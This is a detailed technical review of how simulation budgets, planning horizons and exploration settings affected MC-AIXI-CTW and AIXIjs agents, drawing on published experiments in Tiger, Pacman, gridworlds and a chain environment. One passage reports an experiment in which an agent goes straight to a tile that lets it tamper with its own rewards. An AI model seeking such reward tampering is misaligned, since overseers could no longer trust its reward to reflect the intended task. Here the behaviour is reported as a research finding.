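AIXI needs no special rule for exploration. If its lifetime is $b$ cycles, it can plan in cycle $t$ over all $b-t+1$ remaining cycles. Expectimax then includes everything the agent might gain later from what it learns now. Veness and colleagues consider this horizon infeasible even with sampling. They instead use the longest fixed horizon their computing resources allow, so MC-AIXI-CTW needs occasional exploratory actions.

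A short horizon can exclude later rewards that would justify exploring. Suppose that trying an unfamiliar action loses 3 points but has a 0.1 probability of revealing a way to gain one extra point in every later cycle. Within a horizon of $m$ cycles, the expected benefit is $0.1(m-1)$, which exceeds the loss only when $m$ is at least 32. The longest horizon in the table is 12, so no number of simulations would make the planner recommend this action.

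A longer horizon might not be enough either if the budget stayed small. The estimates can reflect the benefit of exploring only if a simulation tries the unfamiliar action and then uses the discovery for many cycles. With 500 simulations, most of those cycles would fall in the rollout, where actions are random. The simulated agent would mostly fail to use what it discovered, so its returns would understate the value of exploring.

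During learning, MC-AIXI-CTW takes a random action in cycle $t$ with probability $\epsilon\gamma^t$, and otherwise follows the planner. The experimenter chooses $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, and they strongly affect how much the planner matters. In the four-cell 1d-maze, the agent makes only about 90 random moves on average, however long it learns. In TicTacToe, the probability of a random move is still 61 percent after 500,000 cycles. By then, the agent has made about 393,000 random moves, and the planner has chosen only about one move in five. The TicTacToe model therefore depends much less on the learning budget than the 1d-maze model does.

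Veness and colleagues expected a fixed horizon with some random exploration to be good enough because, in many domains, an agent that knows how its environment works needs little planning. They list the need for this rule among their agent's main limitations. The agent performed well in the test domains with random exploration, but they thought harder problems might require something better. The rule's main weakness is that the chance of a random action does not depend on what the agent already knows. In a given cycle, that chance is the same in a situation the agent has seen a thousand times as in a new one.

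### The "pragmatically chosen" horizon of AIXIjs

Some agents in AIXIjs have exploration built into their definitions. The Thompson sampling agent picks a candidate and acts on it for a number of cycles before picking again. The BayesExp agent switches to gathering information for a while whenever it expects to learn enough.

In theory, each of these periods lasts for the effective horizon, the number of cycles after which later rewards are discounted so much that together they carry less than some small share of the total weight. The proofs that these agents act optimally in the long run depend on periods of this length.

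Aslanides replaces the effective horizon with the planning horizon $m$, because the effective horizon cannot be computed exactly for every discount function and in most realistic cases would be far longer than the planner could handle. He accepts that this changes the agents' behavior, but considers the change no greater than the one already caused by planning to a "finite, time-constrained, and pragmatically chosen" horizon instead of looking infinitely far ahead.

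The difference is large at his usual settings, a horizon of 6 and a discount factor of 0.99 per cycle, because the next six cycles carry less than 6 percent of the total discount weight. To cover 90 percent, the planner would need a horizon of 230 cycles, and each simulation would take about 38 times as long. With the substitution, the Thompson sampling agent may also abandon a candidate environment after six cycles, when in theory it should persist for much longer. The proofs of long-run optimality do not cover this shortened version.

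Aslanides describes $\kappa=600$ only as the value he typically used, and gives 400 to 2,000 as the usual range. Waiting time may have influenced the choice, because AIXIjs is a demonstration that runs in a web browser. With these settings, a run of 200 cycles on a 10 × 10 grid takes about ten seconds on a desktop computer. Planning takes up well over 99 percent of the agent's computing time at typical settings, so doubling $\kappa$ would nearly double the agent's running time.

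### What the public code shows

Users configure these programs before the agent's first cycle. Hutter and Visentin's C++ package, *MC-AIXI-CTW*, includes a folder of configuration files and logs of runs in which the agent explored for 5,000 cycles and was then tested for another 5,000. Another C++ version, *mc aixi ctw*, will not start without a configuration file. A Python version has a `--mc-simulations` command-line option, alongside options for the horizon and the depth of the context trees.

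In AIXIjs, the simulation budget is the parameter AGENT.SAMPLES. Visitors to the web page can change it or keep the default before starting a run. The program gives the agent some facts, including the number of actions and the lowest and highest possible rewards, which the planner needs for the UCB formula, but only the planner receives the budget. Aslanides's diagram of the model lists methods for performing an action, generating a percept, updating beliefs, and saving or restoring the model's state, none of which takes the number of simulations.

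In *infotheory 1.1.1*, the Rust library that Noah announced, the calling code sets the budget. The `search` function takes the budget as an argument called `samples`, which has no default value, so the caller must supply a number for every move. The caller could supply a different number each time, but `search` has no rule for choosing the number and never changes it.

In the code for *infotheory 1.1.1*, the search gets its information about the agent through a fixed list of methods. These return the horizon, the limits on rewards, the discount factor and the exploration constant, but none returns the number of simulations. The horizon also has its own field in the agent's configuration, next to the depth of the context trees.

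In the code, as in the published pseudocode, the first simulation from an empty tree isn't counted toward any action. With a budget of 1, the program therefore has no estimates to compare and always returns action 0, whereas Aslanides describes an agent whose budget approaches zero as walking at random. To try every action once from an empty tree, a single search needs one more simulation than there are actions, so TicTacToe, with nine actions, needs ten.

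If the computer can run several threads at once, the library divides the simulations among the threads. With 8 threads and a budget of 500, each thread runs 62 or 63 simulations on its own copy of the tree. The program combines the results only at the end, so no thread can use the others' results during the search. Veness and colleagues had proposed running all threads on one shared tree, with locks to keep them from interfering with each other.

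When 500 simulations are split across 64 threads, each thread gets only 7 or 8. In TicTacToe, a thread that starts with an empty tree uses the first simulation for a random rollout and the others to try six or seven of the nine actions once each. No thread reaches the point of using the UCB rule, so the search only tries first moves and then plays at random. On one thread, the same 500 simulations would build a single tree and concentrate on the better moves. By default, the number of threads depends on the computer's processor, so two people who set `samples` to 500 may run quite different searches. To make their results reproducible, they would also have to fix the number of threads.

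## How much did more simulations help MC-AIXI-CTW?

More simulations improved MC-AIXI-CTW's play, but the number it needed varied by a factor of 100 between domains. In the final version of their paper (2011), Veness and colleagues reported near-optimal play with 250 simulations per move in a small maze and a simple form of poker, and with 25,000 in two games about a hidden tiger. In most domains, 1,000 simulations were enough for good results.

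### How the tests worked

The agent learned with a budget of 500 simulations. At various points, the experimenters turned exploration off and let it play for 5,000 cycles, during which it always took the action the planner recommended. The score was the average reward per cycle over this period, so it excluded random moves and mistakes the agent had made earlier, when its model was still poor.

Veness and colleagues gave the agent 50,000 cycles of experience (500,000 in TicTacToe) using 500 simulations per move, then varied the budget from 25 to 25,000. These tests show how more simulations affect play with a model learned at 500 per move, but not how well an agent would play if it ran 25,000 per move from the start. In Tiger, the planner chose about 16,000 of the first 25,000 moves, so a larger learning budget could have led to different experience and a different model. In the first version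 of the paper, from 2009, the agent learned the models for these tests from purely random moves, which took much less computing time.

Tiger is the two-door game from the earlier examples. In Extended Tiger, the gold is worth 30 and the agent starts seated on a chair. The agent can hear the tiger only while seated and can open a door only after standing up, so it has to listen, then stand, then open a door.

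Kuhn Poker uses a deck of three cards. Each player puts in one chip and may bet one more. The agent plays second against an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy, so it can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average.

The Pacman domain is much larger, with about $10^{60}$ possible states, and its optimal policy is unknown. The agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze that contains food and four ghosts, but it doesn't know the layout. It senses the walls next to it, any food or ghosts in a direct line of sight, and whether there is food nearby.

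The remaining domains are simpler:

- the 1d-maze, a corridor of four cells with a reward in one of them
- the Cheese Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese and senses only the walls around it
- the 4 × 4 Grid described earlier
- TicTacToe against an opponent that moves at random
- Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it

### The budgets for near-optimal play

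Veness and colleagues list the experience and search that the agent needed in every domain except Pacman:

| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Milliseconds per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Kuhn Poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 × 4 Grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
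| TicTacToe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 0.5 |

The last column is the search time divided by the number of simulations. It is imprecise for the shortest searches because the paper rounds times to a tenth of a second. In the 1d-maze and Kuhn Poker, it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 milliseconds. The time per simulation varies by a factor of about four across the table, so the searches in the two tiger games are long almost entirely because of the number of simulations.

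The budgets in the table are not necessarily the smallest that would work. They take only five values, with none between 5,000 and 25,000. If the experiments included no budgets in that range, Tiger might need only 8,000 simulations. The paper also doesn't specify how close to the optimum a score had to be to count as near-optimal.

A large budget can't make up for too little experience. In Kuhn Poker, the agent needed only 250 simulations per move, but it had to play five million rounds first. The tests that varied the budget used a model with 50,000 cycles of experience, one percent as many, so they show how search helps an agent that is still learning the game. A different budget might be best once the model is accurate.

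TicTacToe was slow to learn for another reason. For roughly the first hundred thousand cycles, the agent mainly struggled to avoid illegal moves. In the 2009 version, Veness and colleagues also gave the model information about whether the agent's last move had been legal. With 1,000 simulations per move, this agent quickly learned to follow the rules, an improvement that came from the better model rather than a larger budget.

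### How much did the search tree contribute?

Veness and colleagues tested how much the search tree mattered by comparing rhoUCT with a one-step rollout planner, which builds no tree. This planner chooses every action in each simulation at random, averages the returns for each first action, and then takes the action with the highest average. Its estimates do not approach the expectimax values even with unlimited simulations, because every action after the first is random.

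Both planners had the same horizon and the same amounts of experience and simulation, taken from the table above. Their average rewards per cycle were:

| Domain | RhoUCT | One-step planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 4.94 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cheese Maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| TicTacToe | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
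| 1d-maze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 × 4 Grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Kuhn Poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The one-step planner did well in Tiger because the agent only needs to compare immediate rewards. A random action is equally likely to open either door, so its average loss is the same whatever the agent did before. For an agent that knows the rules, opening the door that seems safe earns an average of −6.5 after one report and, as calculated earlier, 6.68 after two matching ones. Listening always gives −1. The one-step planner would therefore listen until one door had two more reports in its favor than the other, and open that door. If each opened door starts a new round, this is also the best policy in the long run, with an average reward of 1.08 per cycle.

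Extended Tiger requires a longer plan. Standing up is useful only if the agent then opens the correct door, but the one-step planner simulates random actions after it. Half of these open a door, with an average loss of 35. The planner therefore gives standing up a low value even when the agent is almost certain where the tiger is. Its score of −0.97 is close to the −1 per cycle that an agent would get by always listening. RhoUCT can find the plan of standing up and then opening the correct door, which explains its much higher score.

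Rock-Paper-Scissors also rewards planning two steps ahead. If the agent plays scissors, it has a one-in-three chance of losing to rock. After winning with rock, the opponent repeats it, so the agent can win with paper. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, play paper once, and start again. This strategy averages 0.25 per cycle, the same as rhoUCT's score.

When the opponent is certain to play rock, a random reply gains nothing on average, so the one-step planner has no reason to prefer scissors. With an exact model and ties broken at random, it would average 0.10. It scored 0.20, perhaps because small errors in the learned model happened to favor scissors.

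Several of the other differences are too small to interpret. Veness and colleagues don't mention repeated runs or error bars, but one can estimate the role of chance from each problem's rules. For the best policy in Tiger, the average over 5,000 cycles has a standard error of about 0.14, so the scores of 1.12 and 1.11 are indistinguishable, and luck could put both above the theoretical 1.08. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the standard error is only about 0.01, so chance during the test probably doesn't explain the difference of 0.05. These estimates cover only the test. A second learning run would have produced a different model, which might have changed the scores further.

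Veness and colleagues attribute the close results to their "modest set of test domains", where learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. This limits what the experiments can show about the simulation budget. In a domain where planning one step ahead is enough, extra simulations mainly make the estimates more precise, and the agent has little use for a deeper tree.

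Some of these domains don't require simulations. The 2011 paper *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* tested another agent, ΦMDP, on four of them. ΦMDP uses Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each action and updates it after each reward. ΦMDP was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW and finished its experiments in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW needed hours.

MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't store such values between decisions. Veness and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the planner can make good decisions as soon as the model predicts well. The disadvantage is that the agent has to search before every move.

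### Why did Tiger need so many simulations?

The one-step planner ranks the actions in Tiger correctly if its averages are accurate, but it may need thousands of simulations to get accurate averages. Veness and colleagues attribute the large budgets in the tiger games to the amount of planning involved. In Tiger, the large penalties are probably another reason, since they make the returns from random rollouts vary widely.

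If the agent knows the rules, has heard two matching reports and plans five cycles ahead, opening the indicated door is worth 7.68 more than listening. Four random actions follow either choice, each with a one in three chance of a −100 penalty. Their total reward has a standard deviation of about 99, far more than the 7.68 difference the planner has to detect.

With 500 simulations, the one-step planner tries each of the three actions about 167 times. The standard error of the difference between its estimates for opening and listening is then about 11, and the planner wrongly rates listening higher about a quarter of the time. With 25,000 simulations, the standard error falls to 1.5, and the planner almost never makes this mistake.

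Opening a door too early is more costly. After a single report, listening is better by 5.5. The one-step planner would make the wrong comparison in this situation at the following rates:

| Simulations per move | Opening looks better than listening |
|---|---|
| 500 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% |
| 25,000 | 0.03% |

RhoUCT would have different error rates because it divides its simulations unequally and gradually replaces random actions with chosen ones. But it still starts from the same noisy returns, so a budget in the thousands is not surprising even for such a small game.

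In the 2009 version of the paper, Veness and colleagues found that the agent needed at least about 10,000 simulations per move to play Extended Tiger optimally. With fewer, it avoided the doors altogether, much like the one-step planner. Two seconds of search per move, which would allow about 4,000 simulations at the speed the group later measured, were not enough.

More experience did not always help either. In the same domain, the agent's performance fell after about 5,000 cycles and then rose sharply. It fell because the agent had started opening doors while its model was still inaccurate, so it sometimes chose the wrong one. Opening the wrong door loses 100 points, while listening loses only one point per cycle.

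### Why did the 2010 paper give different budgets?

In their 2010 conference paper, Veness and colleagues had already listed requirements for six of these domains. Most of them differ from the 2011 figures:

| Domain | Simulations, 2010 | Simulations, 2011 | Experience, 2010 | Experience, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | 500 | 500 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Tiger | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
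| 4 × 4 Grid | 1,000 | 500 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| TicTacToe | 5,000 | 2,500 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Kuhn Poker | 3,000 | 250 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

The number of simulations fell by a factor of 12 in Kuhn Poker but rose by a factor of 2.5 in Tiger. The horizon and the depth of the context trees were the same in both papers for all six domains, so neither explains the changes.

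The environment model changed from a single context tree in the 2010 agent to the factored model in the 2011 agent. According to Veness and colleagues, the factored model performed at least as well in every domain and slightly better in some. It may have learned faster in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the listed experience fell from a million cycles to 10,000.

In Tiger, the 2011 agent had half as much experience as the 2010 agent and ran 25,000 simulations per move instead of 10,000. More search may have partly compensated for a less accurate model, but the two papers don't report results for enough combinations of experience and simulation count to show this. Search time per move hardly changed, at 10.8 seconds in 2010 and 10.6 in 2011, because each simulation took less than half as long. A researcher who set a limit of about eleven seconds per move would have arrived at the same two simulation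 counts.

The 2010 tests were also shorter, at 2,000 cycles instead of 5,000, which makes their averages less reliable. For the best policy in Tiger, the standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.22. In Kuhn Poker, a player wins or loses at least one chip in every round, so the standard error over 2,000 rounds is at least 0.022, while the best possible average is only 0.056. The same agent could easily appear optimal in one such test and clearly worse in the next.

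The papers also describe the results differently. The 2010 table gives the resources for "optimal performance", although the text calls that performance approximately optimal, and the 2011 table says "(near) optimal". Neither paper gives a numerical threshold for these terms. If one paper required 95 percent of the best possible score and the other 99 percent, they could list different budgets for identical agents.

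The figures of 250 and 3,000 simulations for Kuhn Poker each apply to one program with a particular model and amount of experience, judged by a particular test, so neither is a general requirement for the game.

The researchers could recognize near-optimal play only because they knew the best possible score in these domains. In an unfamiliar domain, a user would have to try several budgets and see whether the score stopped improving. Even this can mislead. In Extended Tiger, the agent kept avoiding the doors until the budget reached about 10,000 simulations, so someone who stopped at 4,000 might conclude that more search would not help.

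At 10.6 seconds per move, a single 5,000-cycle test in Tiger takes nearly 15 hours. The same test with 500 simulations would take about 18 minutes. The longer search does not reduce the agent's reward, because the game does not advance while the agent searches.

### Can better rollouts replace more simulations?

In the Cheese Maze, uniformly random rollouts often run the mouse into walls, with a penalty of 10 each time, and may never reach the cheese. Veness and colleagues tried a rollout rule that the agent learns as it plays. A second predictor, also based on context-tree weighting, learned which actions the planner usually chose in the real maze, and the rollouts drew their actions from its predictions.

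In the 2009 version, Veness and colleagues ran agents with random and learned rollouts for 120,000 cycles, with budgets of 100 and 500 rollouts per move. The agent with learned rollouts learned faster and reached a higher average reward. With 100 random rollouts per move, the agent averaged about −1 per cycle, which is what it would get by wandering around the maze without hitting a wall or finding the cheese. With 100 learned rollouts, its average rose above zero. Since each ordinary move costs 1 and the cheese is worth 10, the agent must have found the cheese in fewer than 11 moves on average.

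The improvement did not require more simulations, but each one took somewhat more work because the agent now had to predict its own actions, at two bits each, as well as the nine bits of each percept. If every bit takes about the same time, this adds at most about a fifth to the time each simulation takes. An agent with random rollouts could then run about 120 simulations in the time it takes to run 100 with learned rollouts.

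The group saw similar behavior in the other domains it tried, but described the experiments as preliminary. The learned rule imitates the planner, so if the planner makes poor choices early on, the rollouts will repeat some of them, and the agent may take longer to discover better ones. The results suggest that this was not a serious problem in the Cheese Maze.

### Pacman

Pacman is the best test of whether more search helps in a difficult domain, since it is by far the largest of the domains. Veness and colleagues tested the learned model at several stages with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 simulations per move. The agent performed better with more experience and with more search.

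The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. It also behaved erratically at times in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. The planner has a horizon of four cycles, so it cannot account for food ten moves away, however many simulations it runs. This may have contributed to the erratic behavior, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

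The experiment shows that increasing the budget beyond the 500 simulations the agent used while learning still helped. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the experiment cannot show whether 5,000 simulations were nearly enough or far too few.

With the same budget of 500 simulations, the agent also scored higher in the separate tests than during learning, when random moves and earlier mistakes lowered its average. Comparing budgets across experiments therefore requires scores that were measured the same way.

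### Randomly generated environments

The experimenters chose these domains and set the horizon and memory separately for each one. Legg and Veness (2011) ran a broader test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, using many environments produced by randomly generated computer programs. The programs were written in a version of BF, a language with eight symbols, and shorter programs were more likely to appear. An agent's score was its estimated average performance over these environments.

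Rewards ranged from −100 to 100. The researchers ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acted at random would score zero overall. They varied MC-AIXI's simulation budget and the depth of its context trees, in runs of 50,000 cycles.

More simulations consistently raised the score. Deeper context trees seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. Legg and Veness suggest that greater depth might become useful in longer runs, when the agent has enough experience to fill the larger trees.

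This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the earlier ones. The agent kept the same settings in every environment, so they could not be tuned to a particular game. There was also no separate test phase, so the chosen budget applied during learning too, and the scores include any effect it had on the agent's experience.

The environments were still small. Almost 40 percent of the generated programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols did not produce very interesting environments. They also discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. Veness worked on both sets of experiments, so this is not an independent replication. The results do show that more search also helps outside the hand-picked domains, but an average over thousands of environments doesn't show how many simulations any one of them needs.

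## What did AIXIjs and later approximations find?

A low score in the MC-AIXI-CTW experiments can come from a poor model or from too little search, and it is often hard to tell which. AIXIjs, released in 2016, includes an agent called AIμ that uses the true environment as its model. If AIμ falls short of the best possible score, the cause must be planning or luck.

Aslanides used AIμ to test the effect of the simulation budget alone. The agent's play approached the optimum as the budget rose, and he considered 400 simulations per move a realistic minimum for his maze. He fixed the budget at 600 in most of his other experiments.

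### Gridworlds, a chain and hand-built models

The standard maze has 10 × 10 tiles, and the agent can move in four directions or stand still. It loses 1 point per cycle for walking and more for bumping into a wall. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives 100 points with probability 0.75 in each cycle the agent spends there, so the best strategy is to find it and stay. The agent observes only which of the four neighboring tiles are walls, so the dispenser looks like an empty tile until it gives a reward.

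Aslanides wanted agents that could solve a maze within about a hundred cycles. Context-tree weighting learns too slowly for that, so he built two models by hand. In the location model, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about which tile holds the dispenser, which it learns when it receives its first reward. In the tile model, the agent starts without a map and estimates separately for each tile whether it is empty, a wall, a trap or a dispenser. This agent may keep exploring after it finds a dispenser, because there could be others.

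A second environment, the chain, tests whether an agent can wait for a large reward. One action always gives 4 points and returns the agent to the start. The other gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, and then it gives 1,000 points.

Two papers from 2017 add further experiments. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares several agents in the maze. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, used the chain to study how agents weigh later rewards. The main settings were:

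| Year | Experiment | Simulations per move | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AIμ in the maze, varying the budget | several values | 6 |
| 2016 | AIμ in the chain, varying the exploration constant | 600 | 6 |
| 2016 | Agents that seek information | 600 | 6 |
| 2016 | Bayesian agent against information seekers | 600, then 2,000 for the Bayesian agent | 6 |
| 2017 | Thompson sampling, equal counts | 600 | 6 |
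| 2017 | Thompson sampling, equal time | as many as fit into 100 milliseconds | 10 |
| 2017 | Geometric and hyperbolic discounting | 10,000 | 10 |
| 2017 | Power discounting | 100,000 | 7 |

The maze experiments usually averaged 50 runs, and the 2016 runs typically lasted 200 cycles. The discounting runs also lasted 200 cycles.

### Planning errors with a perfect model

With very small budgets, AIμ never reached the dispenser, although its model contained the exact location. With 600 simulations it did well but still scored below the theoretical optimum on average.

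Aslanides attributes this mainly to plans that revisit the same tiles. Moving left and then right brings the agent back to where it started, but rhoUCT treats the result as a new situation because it identifies each node by its whole history. With five actions and a horizon of 6, there are 15,625 possible action sequences, but even in an open grid they can end on at most 85 different tiles. A planner that merged histories leading to the same tile could reuse results across thousands of these sequences.

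(Part of the gap may come from the way the thesis calculates the optimum. Its printed formula credits the agent with the dispenser's average reward of 75 in every cycle, including those it spends walking there. For a dispenser ten moves away, this overstates the best average over 200 cycles by 3.75 points.)

An agent that is still learning needs more simulations than AIμ, so Aslanides treats 400 as a loose lower bound for such an agent. Suppose 60 tiles are equally likely to hold the dispenser. Stepping onto one of them in a simulation then produces a reward with probability 0.75/60, or 1 in 80. Even if all 600 simulations visited the same tile, only about seven or eight would find a reward on the first step there. The estimates for different directions therefore depend on the few simulations that happen to find a reward.

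### The horizon and the exploration constant

Changing the horizon had little effect in the maze. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon, so looking further ahead with the same simulation budget adds little reliable information. On many maze layouts, the Bayesian agent could manage with a horizon of 2. Its model assigns nearby unexplored tiles some probability of holding the dispenser, which is often enough to guide it through the maze.

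The horizon matters more when something valuable lies just beyond it. Aslanides built a maze with a tile that lets the agent tamper with its own rewards and receive an enormous reward in every later cycle. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until this tile was six moves away, then went straight to it. Only the short horizon had kept it from going sooner.

In the chain environment, AIμ played optimally with the exploration constant $C$ set to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.01, the search settled on the small reward and missed the large one. At 1, 5 and 10, the agent found the large reward too unreliably to achieve the optimal average.

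The scaling of returns helps explain why 1 is too high. After division by the horizon times the reward range (6 × 1,000), the plan that collects the large reward scores 0.17, while six small rewards score 0.004. After 600 simulations split evenly between the two actions, the exploration bonus for each is

$$1\times\sqrt{\frac{\ln 600}{300}}\approx 0.15$$

The bonus is nearly as large as the better plan's advantage, so the planner keeps simulating the worse one. The default value of $C$ in these planning tests was 1. Lowering it to 0.5 gave optimal play in the chain with the same 600 simulations.

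### Why planning is the bottleneck

At the usual settings, an AIXIjs agent updates its model 600 × 6 = 3,600 times while planning each move, and once more when the real percept arrives. If the location model contains 100 candidates, planning a move takes 360,000 candidate updates.

Updating the tile model takes the same number of steps however large the maze is, whereas the location model has more candidates to update in a larger maze. But the tile model ran significantly slower in the mazes Aslanides tested, because generating each imagined percept took more computation. It would be faster only in larger mazes.

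An agent that seeks information must also calculate its uncertainty in each simulated cycle. Aslanides gives a bound on the running time that grows with the square of the number of candidates. Like his bound for the standard agent, it is loose because it multiplies computation times that should be added. Memory is a smaller problem, since the program rarely used more than 200 megabytes.

### Did a larger budget help the learning agents?

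Aslanides did not vary the budget of the learning agents as systematically as he did for AIμ. Their results with 600 simulations depended heavily on the model. He tested three agents that ignore external rewards and explore instead. The Kullback-Leibler agent seeks percepts that reduce its uncertainty, while the Square and Shannon agents seek percepts that their model considers unlikely. After 200 cycles, they had explored the following shares of the maze (mean ± standard deviation):

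| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77.2 ± 20.6% | 98.8 ± 0.93% |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4% | 86.9 ± 7.8% |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6% | 72.7 ± 10.0% |

With the location model, the Kullback-Leibler agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser, so it then moves at random. The other two agents stay at the dispenser because its payouts remain unpredictable. More simulations would not change either behavior, because both follow from the agents' utility functions and their model.

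The Shannon agent also has a planning problem. RhoUCT needs an upper limit on rewards to scale its estimates, but this agent's internal reward grows without limit as a percept becomes less likely. Aslanides set the limit at 1,000. An ordinary surprise is worth only a few points, which almost disappear when the planner divides them by 6 × 1,000. The exploration bonus then dominates, so the simulations spread almost evenly over good and bad actions. Aslanides suspects that this explains some of the agent's poor results.

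In another experiment, the Square and Shannon agents earned more reward than the Bayesian agent, even though they don't seek reward. Aslanides found this puzzling and reran the comparison with 2,000 simulations per move for the Bayesian agent. The result was similar, so he considered poor planning an implausible explanation and left the question open. Testing one larger budget is fairly weak evidence against that explanation, since in Extended Tiger, MC-AIXI-CTW kept avoiding the doors until it had about 10,000 simulations per move.

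The two accounts of AIXIjs also differ on which model is better for the Bayesian agent. In the 2016 thesis, the agent earned considerably less reward with the tile model than with the location model. The 2017 paper reports that the agent performed significantly better with the tile model, using the same budget and horizon. "Performed better" may refer to exploration rather than reward, since the paper explains the result by saying that the agent has more to learn and more reason to explore.

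Aslanides and colleagues (2017) report another problem with short horizons. Their Bayesian agent did worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it gave one with probability 0.75. A reliable dispenser should be easier to find, because a single visit is enough to rule out an empty tile. They suggest that planning becomes difficult because ruling out tiles quickly leaves few candidates, and these may all be more than six moves away, beyond the planner's reach.

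### Equal simulations or equal time?

Thompson sampling, which plans with one candidate environment at a time, performed poorly with the same 600 simulations as the Bayesian agent. In the 2016 experiment, the Thompson sampling agent did not find the dispenser before cycle 50 in any of its 50 runs. The agent picks a tile, acts as though the dispenser were there, and waits on that tile until it picks again. If the chosen tile is beyond the planning horizon, the agent's plans include no reward and it does nothing useful.

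For a fairer comparison, Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per move and a horizon of 10. Thompson sampling still did worse, but the gap narrowed. Running times in the thesis suggest that, if the computers were similar, the Bayesian agent could run roughly 700 to 1,400 simulations in that time, depending on whether the program was also drawing its graphs. Thompson sampling could run many more because its planning takes less computation.

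The extra simulations may not be the only reason for the improvement. The longer horizon also let the planner consider more distant tiles, and it made Thompson sampling keep each candidate for ten cycles instead of six. Separating these effects would require a test that changed the time limit and kept the horizon at six.

### Can limited search look like impatience?

A discount function determines how much less a reward counts if it arrives later. Lamont and colleagues gave AIμ three such functions and observed when it would wait for the large reward in the chain. With geometric discounting, each cycle of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. With hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is $s$ cycles away has the weight

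$$\frac{1}{1+cs}$$

where $c$ sets how steeply the weight falls (the paper calls it κ, but it has nothing to do with the simulation budget). Plans under hyperbolic discounting can be inconsistent: an agent may prefer to wait when both rewards are far off, then change its mind when the smaller one is close. With power discounting, a reward in cycle $t$ of the agent's life has the weight $t^{-1.01}$. The weights of neighboring cycles become more alike over time, so the agent should become more patient.

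The paper concludes that the agent behaved as theory predicts, provided that the tree search settings were appropriate. The chain is simple enough to check this by calculation. The table compares the large reward, six cycles into the plan, with the total from taking the small reward in each of those six cycles, all discounted using the printed formulas.

| Discounting | Large reward | Six small rewards | Reported play |
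|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.4 | 10.2 | 6.6 | always takes the small reward |
| Geometric, factor 0.5 | 31.3 | 7.9 | switches erratically |
| Geometric, factor 0.6 | 77.8 | 9.5 | always goes for the large reward |
| Hyperbolic, $c=1$ | 166.7 | 9.8 | always takes the small reward |
| Hyperbolic, $c=1.8$ | 100.0 | 7.8 | plans to go for the large reward but never starts |
| Hyperbolic, $c=3$ | 62.5 | 6.5 | always goes for the large reward |
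| Power, from cycle 1 | 163.7 | 9.7 | takes the small reward for about 100 cycles |

The large reward is worth more in every row, so an exact planner would always choose it. Impatience alone cannot explain why the agent often took the small one.

Limited search is a likely explanation for the geometric results. Lamont and colleagues themselves blame the tree search for the erratic play at a factor of 0.5, where they assumed that the two options were nearly equal. In fact the large reward is worth four times as much. The exact agent would switch to it at a factor of about 0.36. (The authors say that the planner needs a horizon of 7 to notice the large reward. If the reward comes one cycle later than the table assumes, the switch moves to about 0.44, which is still below 0.5.)

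The power-discounting results may also come from the search. The published explanation for the change after about 100 cycles is that the agent grows more patient, but under the printed formula it should prefer the large reward from the first cycle. The discounted rewards in the planner's calculations also shrink over time, to about 1 percent of their undiscounted value by cycle 100. Because the exploration constant stays the same, the exploration bonus gains influence and the planner tries more alternatives. This could make the agent find the large reward more often later in the run, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

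Search errors explain the hyperbolic results less well. At $c=1.8$, the agent planned in every cycle to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one, which the authors describe as eternal procrastination. A plan that stays the same for 200 cycles doesn't look like random error. The effect of $c$ is also the reverse of what its definition implies, because a larger $c$ means steeper discounting and should make the agent less patient. The printed formula leads to procrastination only when $c$ is above about 8. The program may have used a different formula from the one in the paper.

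The simulation budgets in this study are much larger than the problem needs. The chain is deterministic and has only two actions, so a horizon of 7 allows just 128 action sequences. Trying each sequence once would have given an exact answer, but the planner ran 100,000 simulations. The study also used different budgets, horizons and exploration constants for different discount functions. Power discounting got a larger budget because the search would otherwise have produced erratic behavior. Differences between the functions may therefore partly reflect these settings.

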